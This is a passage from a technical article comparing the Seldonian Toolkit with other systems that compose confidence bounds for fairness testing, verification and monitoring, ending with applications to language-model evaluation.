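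To use a different interval, the developer writes a new type of leaf based on the Engine's `BaseNode` class. The class has separate methods for preparing the data, estimating the variable, computing its bounds in the safety test and predicting those bounds during the search. The new leaf can replace any of these methods, as the toolkit's own leaves for conditional value at risk and for paired errors do. An error in the predicted bounds can lead the search to poor models, but an error in the safety test's bounds breaks the guarantee. The Seldonian Toolkit already has a function for Clopper-Pearson bounds, which would suit FLIP, but it belongs to the part of the software that tunes settings.

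For models with more than two classes, the Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.nodes.ConfusionMatrixBaseNode* can represent any cell of the confusion matrix, a table of true classes against predicted ones. If a bank's model can approve an application, refuse it or refer it to a loan officer, the bank could limit how often the model refuses applications it should have referred.

The Engine can also estimate base variables from additional data sets. If the bank approved some applicants at random to learn the missing repayment outcomes, it could estimate the false negative rate from that sample and still train the model on its main records.

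### Constraints without typing

In the toolkit's graphical interface, a user uploads a data file and builds each constraint by dragging blocks into place instead of writing a formula. The *Seldonian Interface GUI documentation* lists blocks for measure functions, operators, mathematical functions and constants. Pointing at a measure function shows its definition in plain English, and clicking on it once it is placed brings up a list of groups. Buttons fill in the five common fairness definitions, which the user can edit.

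The interface still requires some technical skill. The user has to download the code, install it from the command line and start a local web server. The interface then saves a file for the Engine or the Experiments library, and somebody has to run one of them in Python. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's home page, future releases will let users train and evaluate models without programming.

Blocks prevent some typing errors, but a user can still build the wrong formula or enter the wrong δ. The documentation calls δ "the confidence level", although it is the acceptable probability of failure. Someone who wants 95 percent confidence could easily type 0.95 instead of 0.05. With the bank's data, a model that barely breaks the demographic parity limit would pass about one time in six at 0.95, compared with about one time in 1,000 at 0.05.

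No published study seems to have tested whether non-experts write correct constraints with the toolkit. Hoag and colleagues report feedback from six groups of computer science graduate students who were applying it to machine learning problems, but the interface is meant for doctors and hiring managers. A useful study would give them a rule in ordinary language and check whether the formulas they write accept and reject the right models. This seems worth testing because the researchers' own formulas contain misprints.

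### The house-price demonstration

Hoag and colleagues demonstrate the toolkit on artificial data about houses in two zip codes. The model predicts a house's price from its size, and the constraint requires similar accuracy in both zip codes. The Experiments library compares the Seldonian algorithm with ordinary linear regression from scikit-learn, a Python library, and plots the results against the amount of data.

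The Seldonian algorithm returned no model until it had roughly 1,000 data points, and the models it returned from then on never broke the constraint. The standard regression returned a model at every data size and broke the constraint every time. More data didn't help the regression because it minimizes overall error, and in these data the line with the least overall error is more accurate in one zip code than in the other.

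The Seldonian models had a higher overall error than the regression, so their predictions must have been worse in at least one zip code. An algorithm can meet a limit on the gap by making the better predictions worse. A user who objects can also cap the error in each zip code.

The demonstration shows how the software works, but it is a weak test of the method. The data are artificial and have only one feature, and the regression was fit without the constraint. The student-grades replication is more informative because it uses real records.

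### The software in 2026

The toolkit seems to have changed little since early 2024. The *seldonian-experiments* page on piwheels, an archive of Python packages, lists 21 regular releases of the Experiments library, from July 2022 to version 0.2.5 on January 14, 2024, and none after that. The Libraries.io page *Core library for Seldonian algorithms* lists version 0.8.11 of the Engine as of January 8, 2024. PyPI's page of the same name describes versions starting with 0 as pre-releases, so the Engine had not reached its first full release by then.

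The Engine supports linear and logistic regression, neural networks written in PyTorch or TensorFlow, and some scikit-learn models. For reinforcement learning, it includes several kinds of policies. The changelog also lists decision trees and random forests, for which the Engine tunes the probabilities at the ends of the branches.

The Seldonian Toolkit's documentation has not kept up with its code. The home page still lists random forests as unsupported. The overview limits group filters to supervised learning, but according to the changelog, reinforcement learning data can now include sensitive attributes. The *Coming soon* page still lists features for spring 2023, though the developers have since added some of them, including a way to automatically choose how much data to hold back for the safety test.

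Hoeffding's inequality is at the top of that list, but the changelog doesn't list it as added. According to the page, it would let the Engine run true Seldonian algorithms instead of quasi-Seldonian ones. Hoag and colleagues describe the toolkit's guarantees as provable, but with the default t formula the guarantees are only approximate. A bank that needs the full guarantee for small groups and rare outcomes would have to write its own leaves with Hoeffding or Clopper-Pearson bounds.

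## The same design in software testing, verification and monitoring

Around 2019, three groups outside the Seldonian work built systems with the same design. In each, a user types a formula, and the software puts a confidence interval around every estimated quantity, combines the intervals by arithmetic and adds up the failure probabilities. These systems evaluate models rather than train them. One tests new versions before release, one checks a finished model on simulated people, and one monitors a model's decisions while it is in use.

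### Testing each new version

Many software teams run a set of automatic tests every time a programmer changes the code, a practice known as continuous integration. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, extend it to machine learning models. A typical test condition in their system, ease.ml/ci, looks like this:

`n - o > 0.02 +/- 0.01 /\ d < 0.1 +/- 0.01`

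Here n is the accuracy of the new version, o is the accuracy of the old one, and d is the share of predictions that differ between them. The condition requires the new version to be at least two percentage points more accurate and to change fewer than 10 percent of the predictions. The language has only these three variables. A user can add or subtract them, multiply them by constants, and join clauses with "and". Renggli and colleagues deliberately left out division.

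The number after `+/-` is the error tolerance, the half-width the user will accept. The Seldonian Engine computes the half-width from the data it is given, whereas ease.ml/ci computes how many test examples the user must supply to reach a chosen half-width. For one variable, Hoeffding's inequality gives this number as ln(1/δ) / (2ε²), where ε is the tolerance.

For a sum or difference, the system gives each side half of δ, as simple halving does in FairSeldonian. Because the two half-widths add, it also divides the tolerance between the sides, in the way that needs the fewest examples. In n − 1.1 × o, any error in o is multiplied by 1.1, so o's term gets 1.1 times as much of the tolerance as n's. If a condition has several clauses, each gets an equal share of δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, testing a condition on this expression and on d once takes about 234,000 examples.

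The first clause above is true if the measured improvement is above 0.03 and false if it is below 0.01. In between, the result is "Unknown", and the system follows whichever mode the user chose beforehand. In "fp-free" mode, which guards against false positives, it rejects the new version, as a Seldonian algorithm would. In "fn-free" mode, it accepts the version, which suits a team that only wants to catch obvious failures.

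The fp-free mode doesn't need to divide δ among the clauses, by Berger's argument about tests that must all pass. The division is necessary in the fn-free mode, where an error in any one clause is enough to reject a good version.

### Using one test set many times

Labeling test examples is expensive, so ease.ml/ci reuses one test set for many versions, typically 32, or about one per day for a month. If the developers never learn the results, the system divides δ by 32. If they see whether each version passes, they can adapt the next one to that result, so the 32 versions are no longer fixed in advance.

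Renggli and colleagues handle this case by counting the versions that could arise. If the developers' choices depend only on past results, there are two possible second versions, four possible third versions, and fewer than 2³² possible versions in all. Dividing δ by 2³² covers them all. The number of examples needed stays manageable because it depends on the logarithm of δ. The next table gives the paper's figures for 32 versions at δ = 0.0001.

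| Tolerance | One variable, results withheld | One variable, results shown | n − o, results withheld | n − o, results shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,536 | 6,279 | 10,696 | 25,668 |
| 0.025 | 10,141 | 25,113 | 42,782 | 102,670 |
| 0.01 | 63,381 | 156,956 | 267,385 | 641,684 |

Guarding against four billion possible versions instead of 32 takes about 2.5 times as many examples. Combining variables increases the number more, since a difference between two variables needs about 4.2 times as many examples as a single variable, almost entirely because each term gets half the tolerance.

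A third option, which suits the bank, is to tell the developers the results but replace the test set as soon as a version passes. Until then, every result they have seen is "fail", so only one history of results is possible, and dividing δ by the number of attempts is enough.

A bank that gets "no solution found" can therefore try again on the same safety data if it set a maximum number of attempts in advance and widened its confidence intervals to allow for them. Allowing for five attempts raises the composed half-width for its demographic parity test from 0.074 to 0.086. A fifth model with a sample gap of 0.04 would still pass, with an upper bound of 0.126 against a limit of 0.15. Allowing for 32 attempts would raise that bound only to 0.139. The bank must stop at the first model that passes, and whoever retrains the model must learn only that the last one failed. If they also saw the composed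 bound after each attempt, the argument would no longer hold.

### Fewer labels for similar models

Renggli and colleagues' users could reasonably label 30,000 to 60,000 examples a month, far fewer than the 267,385 needed to measure an improvement to within one point. The number needed can be reduced mainly because successive versions of a model usually agree. Each test example contributes 1 to the difference n − o if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. If the versions disagree on at most 10 percent of examples, at least 90 percent of these numbers are zero, so their variance is at most 0.1.

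Bennett's inequality uses this limit on the variance. Write p for the largest share of changed predictions and H for the number of versions. The system then needs

(ln H + ln(4/δ)) / (p × h(ε/p)) examples, where h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u.

For p = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 29,000 examples if the developers don't see the results and 67,000 if they do, roughly a tenth of the original numbers. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the small variance. Merging the two accuracies into one list reduces the number little by itself, because Hoeffding's inequality applied to numbers between −1 and 1 still requires about 254,000 examples.

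The team also needs labels only for examples on which the versions disagree, because the others add nothing to the measured difference in accuracy, whatever the right answer is. The software can find the disagreements without labels. Renggli and colleagues estimate that each new version needs 2,188 labels, about three hours' work for one person. That figure uses all of δ for a single test. Covering 32 versions, with the results shown to the team, would take about 6,800 labels per version.

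They tried the system on eight successive models from a competition to classify the emotion in short messages. The condition required an improvement of two points, with a tolerance of 0.02 and δ = 0.002. Hoeffding's inequality would have required 44,268 examples, but the competition had published only 5,509. With Bennett's inequality, 5,509 examples were enough if the developers did not see the results. If the developers did see them, the tolerance had to rise to 0.022. All three versions of the test kept the seventh model and rejected the eighth, and these decisions agreed with the models' accuracies on the test data.

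The code for estimating sample sizes is public, and easeml distributes it as a Python library. *Building Continuous Integration Services for Machine Learning* (Karlas, Interlandi and colleagues, 2020) describes a later system that works with existing development tools.

### Verification on simulated people

*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VeriFair, which checks a finished model on people generated by a program called the population model. In the introductory example, the model being checked is a rule that offers a job to anyone from a top-five college or with more than five years of experience. The population model draws experience from a normal distribution with a mean of 15 years for men and 10 for women. The specification requires women's offer rate to be at least 80 percent of men's.

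VeriFair attaches three numbers to each expression, namely an estimate E, a half-width ε and a failure probability. Its main rules are:

| Expression | Estimate | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y | E₁ + E₂ | ε₁ + ε₂ |
| X × Y | E₁ × E₂ | abs(E₁) × ε₂ + abs(E₂) × ε₁ + ε₁ × ε₂ |
| 1/X, if abs(E) is greater than ε | 1/E | ε / (abs(E) × (abs(E) − ε)) |

Every rule with two inputs adds their failure probabilities. The language evaluates an inequality X ≥ 0 as true if E − ε is at least zero, false if E + ε is below zero, and undecided otherwise. Users can combine these verdicts with "and", "or" and "not"; the first two also add the failure probabilities. The language has no absolute value, but a user can limit the size of a difference by joining two inequalities with "and".

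VeriFair's rules give wider intervals than the interval arithmetic in the Seldonian Engine because every interval is symmetric around its estimate. For the bank's women-to-men ratio, the same two leaf intervals would give 0.90 ± 0.191, or 0.709 to 1.091, while interval arithmetic gives 0.733 to 1.091. VeriFair also divides the failure probability equally among all appearances of the variables, so a rate that appears twice uses two shares.

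This extra caution matters less than it would for a bank with 4,000 records, because VeriFair can generate more simulated people. It draws samples, updates the intervals and applies the rules again until it reaches a verdict of true or false. A loose bound delays the verdict but doesn't cause the software to reject a good model.

In the hiring example, the true offer rates are about 0.98 for men and 0.84 for women, a ratio of 0.86. At a failure probability of 0.05, VeriFair would need about 6,000 simulated candidates of each sex to confirm that the ratio is above 0.80. At a failure probability of one in ten billion, which Bastani and colleagues use in most of their experiments, it would need about 17,000.

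The distance from the limit affects the running time much more. Bastani and colleagues tested a neural network that recognizes drawings of dogs, using a second network to generate drawings in the style of people from the United States and from other countries. The recognition rate for the second group was about 0.59 times the rate for the first. With a required ratio of 0.85 and a failure probability of one in 100,000, VeriFair took five minutes to find the recognition network unfair. With a required ratio of 0.60, it took 84 hours, and with 0.59, it had reached no verdict after 96 hours. Bastani and colleagues prove that VeriFair stops with probability 1 unless a quantity equals its limit exactly or a denominator is zero.

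An older tool, FairSquare, calculates the probabilities by numerical integration and never gives a wrong answer. On FairSquare's own set of 39 small problems, VeriFair was faster on 30. VeriFair finished all 39 within 200 seconds each, while FairSquare failed to finish four within 900 seconds. FairSquare can't handle the drawing network because it doesn't accept programs with loops. VeriFair's code is public.

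VeriFair's verdict applies to the simulated population, and its failure probability doesn't account for differences between that population and real people. If the bank fitted a population model to its 4,000 records, it could generate millions of applicants, but they would add no information about real applicants beyond what the records contain. A failure probability of one in ten billion would then greatly understate the chance that the verdict is wrong about next month's loans. Bastani and colleagues mention that VeriFair could instead use real people as they arrive, but a loose bound would again be a problem, because it requires more people and therefore a longer wait.

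### Formulas attached to running code

Programmers often put assertions in their code, such as a statement that x must be positive at some point, and the program stops if one turns out to be false. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Programming*, propose assertions about fairness. The programmer writes the formula above the function that makes the decisions:

```python
@spec(pr(r|s) / pr(r|¬s) > 0.8)
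def f(x, s):
    ...
```

Here r is the decision and s marks members of a minority. After every decision, the software updates its estimates and intervals, and it stops the program if it finds with enough confidence that the formula is false. (Albarghouthi and Vinitsky thank Philip Thomas, the first author of the 2019 Seldonian paper, for discussions, so the two projects were not entirely separate.)

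The formulas can contain averages, the four arithmetic operations, "and" and "or". They can also compare two people, so a programmer can define "similar" with a function and limit the probability that two similar applicants get different decisions. The software compares each new applicant with all earlier ones, which took about 0.6 seconds per decision when there were a million earlier applicants. Because it only observes decisions, it can't determine what would have happened if an applicant's race had been different. It also isn't designed for fairness definitions that require knowing the correct answer, such as equalized odds.

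Checking after every decision gives more chances for error than a single safety test. An ordinary 95 percent interval is wrong at most 5 percent of the time at any one moment, but the chance of at least one error grows with repeated checks. If a model is exactly at the limit and the software recomputes an ordinary interval forever, it will eventually report a violation. Henzinger and colleagues call their first monitors for whole expressions "pointwise sound", meaning that the guarantee applies to one moment at a time.

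Albarghouthi and Vinitsky apply the union bound across time as well as across variables. Each check gets its own share of δ, and the shares shrink fast enough that their infinite sum is at most δ. For example, the nth check can get δ/(n(n + 1)), which gives the first check half of δ, the second a sixth, and the thousandth about a millionth. All the intervals then hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the software can stop at any time.

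VeriFair has the same problem, since it also checks after each sample, but it uses an inequality designed for repeated checks:

ε = √((0.6 × ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) × ln(24/δ)) / n).

The number of records inside the logarithms accounts for the repeated checks. Here are the half-widths for one approval rate, with a failure probability of 0.025 for both ends together:

| Records | One check | Union bound over all checks | VeriFair's inequality |
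|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.095 | 0.080 |
| 100,000 | 0.0047 | 0.0117 | 0.0082 |

VeriFair's inequality widens the interval by about 70 to 75 percent at both sizes, which takes roughly three times as much data to offset, while the union bound's penalty keeps growing.

With VeriFair's inequality, the bank's composed bound on its gap of 0.04 would be 0.166 instead of 0.114, and the demographic parity test would be inconclusive. But the bank could keep adding applicants and repeating the test. If the sample rates stayed the same, the model would pass after about a third more records.

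### Eight thousand decisions before an alarm

Albarghouthi and Vinitsky used simulated people to test their prototype on a classifier that predicts high or low income. The formula required the rate of favorable predictions for qualified women to be at least 0.9 times the rate for qualified men, and the measured ratio settled at about 0.7. The prototype needed about 8,000 decisions to report a violation at 85 percent confidence. After they changed the classifier so that the ratio fell to 0.6, the prototype needed about 3,800.

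Part of the delay is avoidable because the paper's inequality suits comparisons between pairs of people, and Albarghouthi and Vinitsky note that ordinary rates allow a tighter one. Hoeffding's usual inequality would make the confidence intervals for these rates half as wide, so reaching the same precision would take about a quarter of the data.

Even with the tighter bounds, a monitor can be slow to detect a violation at a small lender. Suppose the bank's model has a true gap of 0.20 after release, above the limit of 0.15. With VeriFair's inequality and three male applicants for every woman, the monitor would need about 26,000 applications to report the violation at δ = 0.05. A bank with 4,000 applicants a year would wait more than six years. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky suggest that developers could watch the estimates and investigate as soon as they settle, without waiting for proof.

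The paper's rules for undecided clauses contain a mistake that could cause false alarms. The printed rule makes an "and" false whenever one of its clauses is unknown, but the result should be unknown unless the other clause is false. Because this software reports violations, a formula with two clauses could set off an alarm after the first decision, when both are unknown. The same rule would be safe in software that certifies fairness, since an unknown clause isn't enough to certify anything. The rule for "or" has a similar problem, because it turns an unknown clause and a false one into a violation. Both case studies use formulas with a single inequality, so neither would have revealed the error.

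### Who pays for a loose bound

| | Seldonian Engine | ease.ml/ci | VeriFair | Fairness-aware programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Train a model and test it before use | Test each new version | Verify a finished model | Watch decisions in use |
| Allowed expressions | Arithmetic, min, max, absolute value, exponential | Sums, differences and constant multiples of n, o and d, joined by "and" | Arithmetic with "and", "or" and "not" | Arithmetic with "and" and "or", including comparisons of pairs |
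| Source of samples | Held-back safety data | Test set of a size the system calculates | Population model | Real decisions as they happen |
| Division of δ | Equal among unique base variables by default | Halved at each sum or difference, equal among clauses, then divided among versions | Equal among all appearances of variables | Equal in the paper's example, and divided over time |
| Inconclusive evidence | No solution found | Reject or accept, as the user chose | Draw more samples | Keep running |
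| Code | Public | Public | Public | Python prototype, no link in the main text |

A loose bound has a different effect in each system. The Seldonian Engine rejects good models, ease.ml/ci needs more labels, and VeriFair takes longer to run. In fairness-aware programming, which monitors a model in use, an unfair model keeps harming applicants until there is enough evidence to raise an alarm. A bank has its own reasons to tighten the bounds in the first three systems, but not in a monitor, because a late alarm lets it keep using the model.

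The Engine and the monitor could be used together, because the safety test covers only applicants who resemble those in the records, while the monitor covers the people who actually apply. But the monitor's intervals also assume a fixed population, so after a gradual change it would average old applicants with new ones. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky suggest dealing with this by dropping older decisions, which would leave fewer decisions to average and so widen the intervals.

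### Later monitors

*Online Fairness Auditing through Iterative Refinement* (Maneriker, Burley and Parthasarathy, 2023) combines the two fairness systems in a monitor called AVOIR. It uses VeriFair's inequality but recalculates the division of δ after each observation to try to reach a verdict as early as possible.

In the AVOIR paper's example, one group has 1,550 observations and the other has 310, the total failure probability is 0.1, and the two half-widths may add up to at most 0.2. Splitting the failure probability equally exceeds this limit, but AVOIR finds a split that meets it, with one share about 2.35 times the other. The paper says the larger group gets the larger share, but the calculation works only if the group with 310 observations gets it. The best split reduces the total half-width only from 0.2004 to 0.1996, so the example works only because the limit lies between these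 two values.

Recalculating the shares from the data also complicates the guarantee, for the same reason that the bank must fix its shares before the safety test. Each of AVOIR's intervals is at least as wide as one that uses the whole failure probability for its variable, so with two variables the total failure probability is at most twice the stated one. Equal shares fixed in advance avoid the complication and, in this example, widen the bound by less than half a percent.

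AVOIR has had a graphical interface since 2025. According to *Interactive Fairness Auditing* (2025), users can choose a standard fairness definition or write their own formula, then explore violations in charts.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses a different method for repeated checks, based on betting games like those behind the tighter intervals for single rates. The method covers regression as well as classification. It also works on data collected for another purpose if the collection probabilities are known, which would suit a bank that approves some applicants at random.

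### Evaluating language models

Recent tools for evaluating language models use parts of this design, but none published in 2025 and 2026 seems to accept a typed formula and return a guaranteed interval for it. *Lumos* (2025) comes closest on the guarantee. A user describes a distribution of prompts and a requirement, such as a probability of at least 0.99 that a response is safe. The method draws independent prompts, counts the safe responses and bounds the probability. Earlier tools of this kind used the Clopper-Pearson interval for the bound. With 299 prompts and no unsafe response, the requirement would hold with 95 percent confidence. Written as a Seldonian constraint, the requirement has one base variable and a constant.

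Other tools compute approximate intervals for one metric at a time. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) uses the bootstrap for most metrics and the Wilson interval for proportions. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a library that compares two models on the same questions and corrects for the number of comparisons. In a ranking of nine models on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, three of the eight gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant after this correction.

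Adding composition to such tools would take little work. Suppose a developer requires two rates to sum to at most 0.05: the share of dangerous prompts that the model answers harmfully and the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. Including refusals prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. In tests on 1,000 prompts of each kind, the model gives 10 harmful answers and wrongly refuses 15 times. Assigning half of δ = 0.05 to each rate gives Clopper-Pearson upper bounds of 0.018 and 0.025. Their sum is 0.043, so the model passes.
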